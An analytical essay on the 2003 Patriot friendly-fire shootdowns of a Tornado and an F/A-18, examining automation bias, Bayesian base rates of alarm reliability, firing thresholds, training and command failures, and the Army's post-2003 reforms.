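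Checking was also far easier in the laboratory. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their measure of automation bias because participants could not verify the answer when one of the three features was completely hidden. Some Patriot engagements may have been more like those rounds. If the F/A-18 crews were looking at a ghost track with a missile's speed and path, they had nothing on the console to check the label against. In the large public survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which was reasonable given that they could not verify the answer and should not be called bias.

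The aids in these studies were wrong between 10 and 50 per cent of the time, because an experimenter with an hour and a few dozen students needs enough errors to measure. An operator may go through months of training and duty without seeing a serious one. Rovira's comparison suggests that people depend more on a machine when it errs less often, though it covers only aids that were right 60 and 80 per cent of the time. Some Patriot units in 2003, however, saw false missiles so often that, by early April, the officers of one battery no longer trusted what the screen showed.

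The effect of danger is harder to assess. Dzindolet and colleagues told their students that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious errors. A battery crew that seems to be under attack may die if it holds fire against a real missile, whereas firing at a false one may kill someone else. Fear would therefore probably increase mistaken launches, but the extra launches would not necessarily result from automation bias. Researchers can't separate fear from bias using an experiment without danger or an accident report that records only what the crew did.

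Almost nothing is known about how teams and commanders affect automation bias. A second person might catch an error, though Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone. A headquarters might know about friendly aircraft, or it might pass on the same false track with added authority. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, not with a biased operator. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

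The encouraging result for West Point cadets doesn't transfer easily to the Patriot crews of 2003, because the two groups' military training encouraged opposite attitudes toward automation. West Point teaches its students about the limits of AI, and the cadets were more doubtful than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

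The cadets' 8 per cent is probably too low for a Patriot crew of 2003, who saw the label first, had less to check it against and had learned to believe it, but we don't know by how much. The findings are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Wrong recommendations make people's decisions worse even when they are free to ignore them, and the harm can grow as the machine gets more reliable.

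A better test would put a Patriot control station crew, a junior officer and an enlisted assistant, in a full simulator for several long shifts. The system would classify tracks correctly most of the time, then researchers would introduce one friendly aircraft mislabeled as a missile and record which data the crew called up before firing. A second crew would work the same shifts seeing the raw track but no label, and comparing the two would show how many of the mistakes the label had caused.

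## Calculating how much trust a warning deserves

An operator who sees a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols turn out to be missiles, but tests often measure how often the system recognises a real missile. These two rates can differ widely, and a system that correctly identifies almost everything in the sky can still be wrong in a large share of its alarms.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

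Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, connects the two numbers. Let H mean that a track is a hostile missile, F that it is friendly, and A that the system raises an alarm. The chance that a track is both hostile and flagged is P(A) × P(H | A), where the bar means "given". It is also P(H) × P(A | H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives:

P(H | A) = P(A | H) P(H) / [P(A | H) P(H) + P(A | F) P(F)]

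The denominator, P(A), combines alarms that come from missiles and alarms that come from friends. P(H), the share of missiles among all tracks before any alarm, is the *base rate*.

The Defense Science Board reported 9 ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition sorties in the 2003 war. Suppose the Patriot system flags 99 per cent of missiles and mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. Both rates are invented, since the real ones are not public. The system then gives about 8.9 true alarms and 4.1 false ones. About 68 per cent of its alarms are right and the rest are for friendly aircraft, even though it labels 99.99 per cent of all objects correctly.

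The share of correct alarms depends much more on how rarely the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile than on how many missiles it detects. If it caught every missile, the share would rise only to 69 per cent. If it mistook one friendly sortie in 100,000, the share would rise to 96 per cent, and at one in 1,000 it would fall to 18 per cent. Preventing these mistakes seems to have had a lower priority in Patriot's development. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons tests from 1994 to 2001, said in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that friendly fire did not get the same spending or priority as hitting the target.

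The actual record looks better than the example. Nine of the eleven engagements Hawley counted, or 82 per cent, were against real missiles. The other two amount to one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 sorties. But these figures cover only shots, and crews did not shoot at every alarm. According to *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*, ghost missile tracks appeared on Patriot screens hundreds of times before and during the invasion. CBS News reported that the computers usually corrected such mistakes by themselves.

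If a hundred of those ghosts appeared during the war, 9 of 109 alarms were right, or about 8 per cent. This is a rough guess, because several batteries may have raised an alarm for the same real missile and nobody has published a count of true or false alarms. Still, 82 per cent almost certainly overstates how far a crew could trust a symbol when it first appeared.

### What the sortie count leaves out

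The US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom – By the Numbers* (2003) lists 41,404 sorties over 30 days, rounded here to 41,000. Tankers and transport aircraft flew about 40 per cent of them, and many of these may never have passed in front of a Patriot radar. The total excludes flights by Army helicopters and special forces, some of which probably did pass in front of one.

A larger problem is that each sortie gives the system many chances to make a mistake, since several batteries might track the same jet, each for minutes at a time. Suppose each sortie produced a hundred observations, or 4.1 million in all, in line with the Defense Science Board's estimate. An error rate of one in 10,000 *observations* would then mean 410 false alarms, and only about 2 per cent of alarms would be right. To get back to 4.1 false alarms, the system could err only once in a million observations.

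Those hundred observations are not independent either, because a jet with a dead transponder on a missile-like descent looks much the same to the radar from one second to the next. It may cause an error every time or not at all. Anyone who reads "one in 10,000" in a test report therefore needs to know what the testers counted.

The count of nine missiles is also incomplete, because it covers only those that Patriot engaged. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. Of the 14 that Patriot did not engage, four were out of range and one blew up soon after launch. The Army did not officially explain the remaining nine, although it implied that at least three were not heading for anything worth defending. Patriot hit the missiles it engaged, but the public record does not show how many others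 it failed to recognise, so the 99 per cent detection rate is also untested.

### A separate figure for each kind of warning

The table keeps the invented error rates and the 41,000 sorties, and changes only the number of real missiles.

| Real missiles | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 19% |
| 9 | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
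| 125 | 123.8 | 4.1 | 97% |

The last row uses the 125 ballistic missiles that US Army air defenders engaged during the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1400 Iranian Missiles and Drones in Epic Fury*. They stopped more than 1,200 missiles and drones in a later operation. The number of friendly sorties was surely different, so the 97 per cent is only illustrative. But a crew that had learned from 2003 to doubt every missile symbol would have been dangerously sceptical in a war like that.

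The base rate can also change within days. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries began reacting to false targets on 18 January, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. The first real ballistic missile attack on the Kuwait theatre came on the evening of 20 January, so every missile that Patriot had reported there until then was false.

Different labels can have different base rates on the same night. The Patriot system labeled the Tornado an "anti-radiation missile", and Iraq probably fired none of those. The Times reported that Iraq fired none at coalition ground systems, and Haulman (2015), in *What Happened to the Iraqi Air Force?*, found that Iraqi aircraft flew no sorties during the invasion. That rules out a launch from an Iraqi aircraft, the usual way to fire such a missile, but not a launch from the ground. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation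 missile alarm was false, however good the software was.

Nobody could be certain before the war that the number would be zero. The Air Force had counted about 325 Iraqi combat aircraft, while Haulman, using a commercial reference book, gives 135 for 2002. But the Air Force also rated Iraqi aviation's operational capability as low. If its planners had allowed one chance in ten that Iraq would fire a single anti-radiation missile during the whole war, then with the same error rates, an anti-radiation alarm would have been right about 2 per cent of the time. Even 2 per cent may be too high, because the Ministry of Defence described the criteria for this label as very broad, which probably made false alarms more common than one sortie in 10,000.

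Judging by shots alone, a crew that applied the overall 82 per cent to both labels would have trusted the ballistic missile label slightly too little and the anti-radiation label far too much. Training that teaches crews to trust "the system" gives them a single figure, when they need at least a separate one for each label.

### How sure a crew must be before it fires

Even a correct probability does not settle whether to shoot. Let p be the probability that the track is a hostile missile, C_F the cost of hitting a friend and C_M the cost of letting a missile through. If the crew fires, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_M. Firing is the better choice when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F, which means when p is above

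p* = C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If letting a missile through is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the crew should fire when the target is more likely than not to be a missile. If letting a missile through is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to a probability of 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In 2003 the coalition feared that Iraqi ballistic missiles might carry chemical warheads, so a low threshold for ballistic missiles was reasonable.

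The formula assumes that an interceptor always destroys its target. An unreliable interceptor raises the threshold, because the crew risks killing a friend for a smaller chance of stopping a missile. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in 1991, told CBS News that the best evidence supported two to four intercepts out of 44. At three in 44, a crew would need to be about 94 per cent sure before firing, if killing a friend and letting a missile through are equally bad. By 2003 the interceptors worked far better, which made it easier to justify firing on doubtful evidence. The threshold also falls when there is no aircraft near a false track, because a mistaken shot then wastes only an interceptor.

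Because of this threshold, a mistaken shot does not by itself prove over-trust. Suppose a crew knows that 68 per cent of ballistic missile alarms are right and thinks a missile strike is four times as bad as losing a friendly aircraft. Its threshold is 20 per cent, so it fires on all thirteen alarms. On average it stops nine missiles and shoots at four friendly aircraft. The crew trusts the label exactly as much as it should, and it could defend its policy in advance even though it expects those four mistakes.

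A second crew that believes every alarm would fire on the same thirteen tracks, so an investigator could not tell the two crews apart by counting their shots. They would act differently only if the label's reliability fell below the threshold, in which case the first crew would hold fire and the second would still shoot. To show over-trust, an investigator needs evidence of what the crew believed or checked and an estimate of how reliable the label was at the time.

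The anti-radiation label was probably too unreliable to justify firing. If it was right 2 per cent of the time, firing made sense only if a hit by the missile would be about 41 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Such a missile homes in on the radar, not the crew, and the one that the American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery hurt nobody. That may have been luck, and a battery without a radar leaves the troops it protects exposed to ballistic missiles. Still, losing one radar seems unlikely to be 41 times as bad as losing a jet and its crew. Even if the label was right 19 per cent of the time, a hit would have to be about four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft to justify firing.

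### The value of waiting

Besides the two options considered so far, the crew can often hold fire for a while and look again. Waiting helps only if new information might change the decision, and it risks letting a real missile through.

Let r be the chance that a delay exposes a friendly aircraft as friendly, and q the extra chance that a real missile gets through because of the delay. Assume that the crew fires at the end of the wait unless the label has changed, and that a real missile never loses its label. Waiting then beats firing at once when

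(1 − p) × r × C_F > p × q × C_M

The left side is the expected harm avoided by sparing friendly aircraft, and the right side is the expected harm from delay. The 86 per cent from the simulated test of a 60-second wait can serve as a value for r, although that test involved aircraft, not tracks already labelled as missiles. If p is 68 per cent and a missile strike is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the wait is worthwhile if it adds less than about 40 percentage points to the chance that a missile gets through. If a missile strike is ten times as bad, the limit drops to about 4 points.

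Against some missiles, a one-minute pause would easily exceed that limit. The Arms Control Association reported that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7, so the pause would have used up most of that time. A shorter pause might still be useful. A warning timeline in Postol's analysis allows about 20 seconds "to get best track" on an Al Samoud, another Iraqi ballistic missile, after it clears the horizon.

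The two shootdowns differ considerably in r. For the Tornado, r was high, since the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it came in to land. If the Patriot crews in the F/A-18 case were looking at a ghost whose path closely matched a missile's, r may have been close to zero for as long as the ghost lasted. In that case, waiting another half-minute would have helped them very little.

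### What a second report is worth

Crews can also ask someone else for a second report. Its value is easiest to work out in odds, the chance that there is a missile divided by the chance that there isn't. The second report multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the report is if there is a missile than if there isn't.

Suppose the odds of a real missile are 1 to 1,000 before any report, and a battery's report has a likelihood ratio of 100. One report raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 100 again, to 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent.

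"Independent" here means that, when there is no missile, a mistake by the first battery does not make a mistake by the second more likely. If one cause misleads both batteries, the second report would follow the first whether or not the missile was real. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the odds stay near 1 to 10. An operator who treats the two reports as independent will put the probability of a real missile at 91 per cent when it is about 9 per cent.

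Partial dependence between the radars reduces the value of a second report nearly as much as complete dependence does. Assume that a real missile always shows up on both radars and that each radar alone gives a false report 1 per cent of the time, which produces the ratio of 100. If the second battery repeats one in ten of the first one's mistakes, its report multiplies the odds of a real missile by 10 instead of 100, and the final odds are even. If it repeats half of them, the final odds are 1 to 5. The arithmetic therefore gives little support to the operators' growing confidence in the F/A-18 case, unless somebody knew that their batteries rarely made the same mistake.

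People's reports can also depend on the warning they seem to confirm. After a false Scud warning on 17 January 1991, units around Dhahran in Saudi Arabia reported confirmed impacts and even collected "Scud fragments", according to the U.S. Department of Defense. The first real attack on the theatre came three days later. A hospital unit that spent two hours in gas masks later heard that radar had confused returning American B-52 bombers with Scuds. On 18 January, Patriot reacted to a false target at Dhahran, and one unit reported seeing a Scud fly south. A report credited Patriot with an interception and added that another missile had hit a district where American troops were living. These observers did not provide independent checks on the alarms, because the alarms shaped how they interpreted noises and debris.

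A second source is useful if it fails for different reasons. Infrared satellites look for the heat of a launch. They caused most of the 60 or more other false alarms that the department counted in 1991, probably because bombs, flares and fires also give off heat. But stray radar signals do not look like a launch to a heat sensor, and a fire does not produce a missile's track on radar, so when both sources report a missile, multiplying their likelihood ratios is much closer to correct. The lack of a satellite warning is also evidence that a target is false. Patriot's false targets on 18 January came without any launch warning from the surveillance systems. In 2003 Space Command also identified a false track, the one that a battery had engaged automatically before the Tornado's loss, but the interceptor had already launched.

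## Why Patriot crews trusted the system, and whether that caused the shootdowns

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how Patriot units had come to shoot down two friendly aircraft. Boards of inquiry had already reconstructed the engagements step by step. Vane wanted to know instead how his branch had reached the point where, in Hawley's words, the incidents were "almost inevitable".

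Before the study began, Vane already suspected that operators lacked vigilance, did not take in what their displays showed, and had an "absolute trust in automation". For the study, which became the Patriot Vigilance project, Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. In October they gave Vane a causal chain that ended in the over-trust he had suspected. The chain may still be right, but Vane had framed the question, and Hawley does not mention interviewing the crews who fired.

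### How the trust built up

Hawley's chain starts with the jobs designers left to people. As the computer took over more of each engagement, the crew had to "take care of" whatever it could not handle. According to Hawley, Patriot's developers gave little attention to what those jobs were, whether people could do them, or how to train crews for them. One of the hardest was noticing when the computer had mislabeled a track. The Army assumed operators would make up for known weaknesses in classification but never tested whether they could.

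The Army's specialists in human performance missed the problem too. Hawley, who was one of them, reviewed some 20 years of their assessments and found that the specialists had kept checking controls and display symbols and handing out questionnaires, as if Patriot were still operated manually. When tests did reveal problems with operators' performance, officials often dismissed them as isolated training issues that units could fix later, and most were never fixed.

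The developers knew from operational tests that Patriot could misclassify tracks. They kept looking for technical fixes, such as artificial intelligence and ways to recognise an aircraft without a transponder reply. That was reasonable as a long-term plan, but crews needed a warning in the meantime. Hawley writes that either nobody told the units about the problem or the units did little about it.

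The 1991 Gulf War made the Army less receptive to warnings about Patriot. The system seemed to have beaten Iraq's Scud missiles, and Hawley said the Army came home "very full of itself". NBC News reported that congressional investigators later found Patriot had intercepted very few Scuds. Hawley also heard of several near-misses during that war between friendly aircraft and Patriots in automatic mode, but none ended in a shootdown. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a loop in which errors that cause no visible harm leave an individual operator's confidence intact, and the Army seems to have gone through the same loop.

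After the war the Army cut crews' training and the experience it expected of them. It taught them to fight an air battle much as it taught them to pack up and set up their equipment, by drilling a routine until they could perform it. Commanders then tested them on the routine, and a crew that passed looked ready for combat. The Army's inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Personnel officers also tended to assign inexperienced soldiers to the battery's control station and the battalion's command centre, where the decisions were made.

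The Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Before the invasion, two operators in Echo Battery, neither of whom took part in the later shootdown, told Riggs that their job required quick thinking, and one also stressed fast reactions. But the trust was not universal. A soldier in another battery, which shot down the first Iraqi missile over Kuwait, admitted that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

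The Army's lessons-learned centre also reported in a 2003 briefing that tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied", according to Government Executive. This is a separate problem from misplaced trust, because an officer who doubts a label still has to know which other tracks to look at and what a returning jet should look like. Making crews more sceptical would therefore have helped less than it seems.

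### What readers can check

The best-supported part of the explanation is that crews were trained to trust the system. The Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board both said so publicly.

The evidence about how badly the Army prepared its crews is much harder to check. Hawley says that several phrases he quotes without a reference, including the charge of "blind faith in technology", come from classified inquiry reports. The Army inquiry's criticisms of rote drills and limited training are public only because he quoted them. He does not name the tests that exposed the misclassification problem or give figures for the crews' experience. In a September 2003 information paper, the U.S. Army conceded only that training and interoperability problems "may have been a contributing factor".

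Hawley had access to the documents and little reason to invent quotations from them, so his account deserves considerable weight. But outsiders cannot see what he may have left out, such as evidence that a crew did check the track before firing.

### Nine successes under the same doctrine

Crews had the same training and doctrine in all eleven engagements in Hawley's count, and nine of those engagements destroyed real missiles. Trust therefore can't explain why the other two went wrong. Both began with a false label, and trust contributed only if it kept someone from catching the error.

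The Defense Science Board gave more weight to the information crews lacked. It identified three shortfalls: the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF, the lack of a shared air picture, and a mismatch between Patriot's largely automatic operation and airspace with many friendly aircraft. Over-trust is part of the third shortfall. The board did not rank the three, and it warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes.

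All three applied to the Tornado. A working transponder would have saved it even if the crew had trusted Patriot completely, and a good data link might have. The board found that the links and the ability to match tracks between radars were "simply not there", so a battery could be "very much alone".

The second shortfall explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because the batteries and command centre were in contact that night. Sharing more information would have helped only if some of it came from a source that the same fault could not affect.

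Hawley presents the board's recommendations as reinforcing his own. The board had finished its work by June 2004, so it did not copy his conclusions. But both groups drew on the military's investigations of the same events, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide.

### Who could have given the crew better information

In a master's thesis at MIT, McCarthy analysed the Tornado's loss and traced the missing information up the chain of command. His supervisor was Nancy Leveson, an engineer who treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, each level of an organisation sets limits on the level below and needs feedback to know whether those limits are working. Accidents happen when a limit is missing, or when somebody's mental picture of the situation (the "process model") no longer matches reality. The analyst asks at each level why people's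 actions made sense to them.

McCarthy did this for seven levels, from the battery and the aircraft up to the combined headquarters in Qatar, and found false beliefs at several of them. The Patriot crew believed they were defending themselves against a missile and that Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft. Main and Williams believed their transponder was working. Their air wing relied on the ground check and assumed the aircrew would learn of any later fault. McCarthy suggests that the battalion may have thought a battery without a data link could still recognise friendly aircraft.

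On this account, at least three groups besides the Patriot crew trusted IFF too much. McCarthy treats the crew's training to trust Patriot's labels as part of the context for their actions. He holds battalion headquarters responsible for not teaching them target identification. Headquarters had also let the battery operate without Mode 1 codes.

He writes that the battalion could have sent narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles over the voice relay, and that the crew could have typed them into the computer. If he is right, commanders in Kuwait could have corrected the overly broad label before the shootdown, without new software.

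McCarthy gives no source for this. He worked from the public summaries, and some of the beliefs he attributes to headquarters are his guesses about what would have made its decisions sensible. His method works well for finding people who could have prevented the accident, but it doesn't measure how much each of them mattered. It therefore can't show whether over-trust in the control station was a large or small cause.

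### Decisions made years before the war

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the way the Pentagon buys software had made Patriot dangerous long before the 2003 crews used it. Military software projects usually follow a "waterfall" sequence, in which officials specify the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it near the end. By then it costs too much to change the basic design. Ding expects this to produce confusing controls, as well as hazards that people discover too late to remove or never discover at all.

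The Army used Patriot with faults that were already known. Hawley described an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. User tests had exposed the fault, but the Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway. In February 1991, during the war that left the Army so confident in Patriot, a timing error in the system's software let a Scud through to a barracks at Dhahran, where it killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

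The Tornado shootdown partly fits the same pattern, since testers had found the misclassification problem and the software still had it in 2003. Ding's theory explains well why the problem remained, but not why nobody warned the crews, which would have required a briefing but no new code. If McCarthy is right about the criteria, the label was also adjustable in the field.

Ding also overstates the contractor's role. He attributes the poor IFF performance to technology developed by Raytheon and cites the Defense Science Board, but the board's public summary criticises Mode 4 in general and does not blame Raytheon. The transponder that failed was aboard a British aircraft. Ding's evidence that Patriot followed the waterfall sequence comes largely from Hawley, so his account offers a theory to explain Hawley's testimony more than independent support for it.

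### Could a better organisation have prevented them?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the design of some systems makes accidents inevitable, because their parts interact in ways that nobody can foresee and one step follows another too fast for people to intervene. He called such accidents "normal", and Hawley counts the Patriot shootdowns among them.

The loss of the F/A-18 is a good example of an unforeseeable interaction. In Hawley's account, it required a false track, launchers on standby, an order that automatic mode turned into a launch, and a seeker that found the wrong object. People might have foreseen each of these, but they were unlikely to foresee the combination. The Tornado is a poorer example because testers already knew that Patriot could make this kind of mistake, and no one had fixed the problem.

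Perrow's theory also includes a dilemma about authority, because fast-moving systems need central control but complicated ones need decisions from people close to the problem. Patriot failed under both arrangements. The battery that shot down the Tornado decided to fire on its own, although headquarters had the wider picture. Ten days later a command centre gave the order, and the battery had no time to check the track data at its own consoles. Moving authority up or down would therefore not have solved the problem unless the information had moved with it.

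Other researchers point to organisations that run dangerous systems for years with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier deck crews and nuclear submarines. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them *high-reliability organisations*. Their people stay wary, study small failures and let expertise override rank when something looks wrong. Hawley judges that Patriot units did not meet that standard. For example, according to Riggs, the first account of the Tornado's loss to reach Echo Battery blamed the two dead airmen, so soldiers there did not learn from it that Patriot could mistake a jet for a missile, which they needed to know.

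Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, since they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. He cites the Ministry of Defence's summary, which also includes the finding that a delay would probably have led Patriot to reclassify the Tornado. Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire on the second F/A-18, despite orders to launch, is further evidence against him. Its officers had more time than Echo's, but they also had to be willing to use it.

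### Would a sceptical crew have held fire?

One way to test whether over-trust caused a shootdown is to imagine a sceptical crew with the same screen, radio links, rules and time. This crew does not know that the track is friendly, but wants some evidence for the missile label before acting on it.

In the Tornado case, such a crew could have looked at the track's speed and held fire for part of the minute they had. The Board of Inquiry's finding about delay is the strongest evidence that this would have worked. The Cove's article concludes that the crew would have been more likely to override the label if they had seen the full air picture, but better information might have saved the Tornado however much the crew trusted the system.

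A sceptical crew seems somewhat more likely than not to have spared the Tornado, but there are reasons for doubt. Its members would have had the same weakened skills at following aircraft. McCarthy describes the Tornado as making a combat landing, staying high and then diving steeply towards the runway, which would have looked more like a missile. However, he cites no source, and the ministry wrote only that the descent had just begun. The label also had to change before the crew ran out of time.

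The real crew may have checked the information on their consoles. The ministry did not publish what they called up or how much of the minute they used. If they checked the speed and found it ambiguous, their mistake was not automation bias.

The F/A-18 shootdown is different because two sets of people could have been sceptical, the first being the tactical director and his staff. If Hawley is right that the director only wanted to prepare, a sceptical director might have given the same order, since getting the launchers ready would keep his options open while he checked the track. He needed to remember what "ready" did in automatic mode, and doubting that the track was a missile would not have reminded him. If Central Command is right that his staff meant to launch, scepticism could have made more difference. But they had reports from two batteries and a predicted impact on one of them, and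 intelligence briefings had led the battalion to expect chemical attacks in that area.

To check the data, Echo's crew would have had to delay following an order from headquarters while their screen showed a missile coming at them. If the track was a ghost, the data might have supported the missile label anyway. Even a sceptical crew would probably have failed to stop the system from firing.

Alpha's restraint shows that doubt could save an aircraft that night. If Alpha received the same form of order as Echo, its officers' delay in obeying may have mattered as much as their scrutiny, because they held off before an automatic launch could begin.

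### Bias, training and orders

The term "automation bias" describes what an operator did with a machine's output but does not explain why. An officer may rely on a machine's label because people tend to do so, because her instructors taught her to, or because a superior has told her to act. Hawley uses the term for the first two reasons without distinguishing between them.

Training is enough to explain why the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the system. They did what their instructors had taught and the self-defence rules allowed. A personal tendency to over-trust automation may also have contributed. Skitka's students had not been taught to trust their automated system, yet they followed most of the false instructions they received. The Army's training reinforced a tendency that many people already have.

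Echo's crew also had an order. Hawley writes that the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do. That is hard to reconcile with Central Command's finding, reported by NBC News, that the procedures for obtaining launch status had been violated. Central Command did not publish which procedures were violated or who violated them. If the command centre skipped a required check, training and obedience do not fully explain what happened there.

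The following day's events suggest that ignorance mattered more than a fixed habit of trust. Echo's officers held fire on fifteen apparent missiles because they no longer believed the screen. Their behaviour had changed in one night, without new training or software. A frank briefing before the war might have had some of the same effect, although it might also have made them slower to fire at real missiles.

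Nathan White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told The Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible. Someone who doesn't blame the soldiers can still think that their reliance on the system helped to kill Nathan White.

### Hindsight

Hawley accused the Army of hindsight bias for recommending a reprimand of the tactical director, but his own account is open to the same criticism. Anyone who knows that the track was a Tornado can pick out the descent towards an airfield, the silent transponder and the other jet nearby as warnings. The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles and did not know which track would matter. Rote drills and overconfidence likewise look like causes because investigators started from the shootdowns and worked backwards. Nobody studied the nine successful engagements in the same way to see how often crews had checked a track's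 label before firing.

Hawley has one good answer to this. In 1992 he wrote a paper on automation in air defence and warned developers and trainers about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, without success. After the shootdowns he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior technical specialist on the investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

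The specialist already knew the outcome, and Hawley never published that first version, so readers cannot compare its predictions with the events. It summarised general research on people and automation, which would support a warning of trouble without identifying the anti-radiation label or the standby order. But the warning was written eleven years before the shootdowns, so it was not hindsight. It is good evidence that the Army could have foreseen the danger of over-trust, but much weaker evidence that over-trust killed these three men.

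## What the US Army changed in Patriot after 2003

After Patriot fire killed Nathan White, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging any target unless the Air Force controller specifically authorised it. Hawley writes that the ban covered even self-defence, the rule under which a crew had shot down the Tornado.

In Hawley's view, this "took Patriot out of the fight". A short-range ballistic missile can land before a unit can send a request to the controller and get an answer. Patriot units fired no more missiles during the invasion, and Hawley adds that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot.

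He doesn't say when the order was given. Riggs's sources said that Echo Battery still had authority to fire on the day after White's death. Either the Air Force gave the order later than that, or the order had not reached the battery, which was out of contact with its command centre.

### Under-trust by a whole command

Hawley also warns about operators who trust automation too little and don't give it the freedom needed in a heavy missile attack. The Air Force's ban similarly restricted automation for every crew. It treated Patriot's ballistic missile and anti-radiation missile labels alike, although the ballistic missile label had proved far more reliable.

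The Air Force had some reason to restrict both ballistic missile defence and self-defence shots at supposed anti-radiation missiles. A narrower order could have stopped only the self-defence shots, but it would not have saved White, because the false track that led to his death was labelled a ballistic missile.

The ban showed under-trust if the commanders who imposed it expected more Iraqi missile attacks, because it left troops exposed. But if they thought Iraq had almost no missiles left, most new alarms would be false and holding fire made sense. The Air Force's reasoning isn't public. No missile came, but Hawley attributes that to luck, so it doesn't show whether the ban was justified.

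Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force still had authority over any Patriot shot. He does not explain how crews get permission in time. Army air defenders engaged 125 ballistic missiles during the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel, so commanders must have found some way to give it, perhaps by approving certain kinds of target in advance.

### Satellite radios and a bigger command post

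In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced two main technical changes. It had added satellite radio to the battalion's coordination centre, giving it voice and data contact with the headquarters that identify targets and authorise fire. It had also improved the software that identifies, classifies and correlates tracks. (Correlating means working out whether tracks from different radars belong to the same object.)

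The satellite radio fixed only part of the problem. The battery that shot down the Tornado had lacked a proper link to its own battalion, one level below the link the radio provided. In the F/A-18 case, the battalion might have used the radio to ask for a second opinion, but this would have helped only if someone above it had different evidence and could pass it on within seconds. The Army did not say whether it had changed the feature that turned an order to ready the launchers into a launch.

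Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's advice that Patriot should move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy, and that crews should train on confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises". The Army's most ambitious response was a fire coordination centre inside the battalion command post, modelled on the room from which a US Navy cruiser's crew fights. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the battery's control station and the old coordination centre. Hawley thought the Army was accepting that "two people inside a van" could no longer run an engagement.

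More people with a wider view might catch a wrong label, but they also take time to consult one another. Hawley wrote that the Army still had to show that the centre improved the accuracy of decisions and could make them quickly enough.

### The PDB-6 test

The Army tested the centre together with Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software release meant to correct the weaknesses that had surfaced in Iraq. Hawley's team, which assessed the human side of the test, watched the test unit train from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The team became alarmed because the unit was completing its training events but its crews were not reaching the required level of performance. Instructors gave the crews poor feedback and paid too little attention to fighting an air battle, the focus of the test.

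Hawley reports that fratricides like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" in the test, though the aircraft shot down were presumably all simulated. The system dropped tracks or correlated them wrongly, and units lost their network connections. Hawley does not say how many friendly aircraft crews shot down or how many they correctly spared, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

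Hawley had warned that poorly trained crews would make it hard to judge the new software or the fire coordination centre. A well-trained unit might have done much better with both, so the result doesn't prove that either was useless. But the Army was going to give this equipment to ordinary units, and its evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more of operators than the current training standard provided. Hawley argued from that finding that the system had become too complex for its crews to use effectively unless training changed.

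The request to release PDB-6 to units mostly ignored this problem. According to Hawley, it contained the usual assurance that all was well with the system. Part of the trouble was that test officials counted soldiers' performance under "supportability", alongside things such as maintenance, and not as part of the system's performance. A Patriot could therefore be rated well even if its operators kept shooting at the wrong aircraft.

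### Teaching crews to question a label

According to Hawley, the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. Instructors now show trainees incidents like the two shootdowns and teach them how to query the system for evidence for or against a label. The Army also increased oversight of the decision to fire. This training would have given a crew a better chance of sparing the Tornado, if the crew had time to use it.

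By 2017, however, the Army had not lengthened training by much. It had mostly added new material to old courses and had not adopted the new approaches that researchers recommended. Soldiers still moved on from the consoles before they became proficient. Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when crews faced unexpected events they had not trained for. A crew may learn to question the specific false label it was trained on and still accept a different one.

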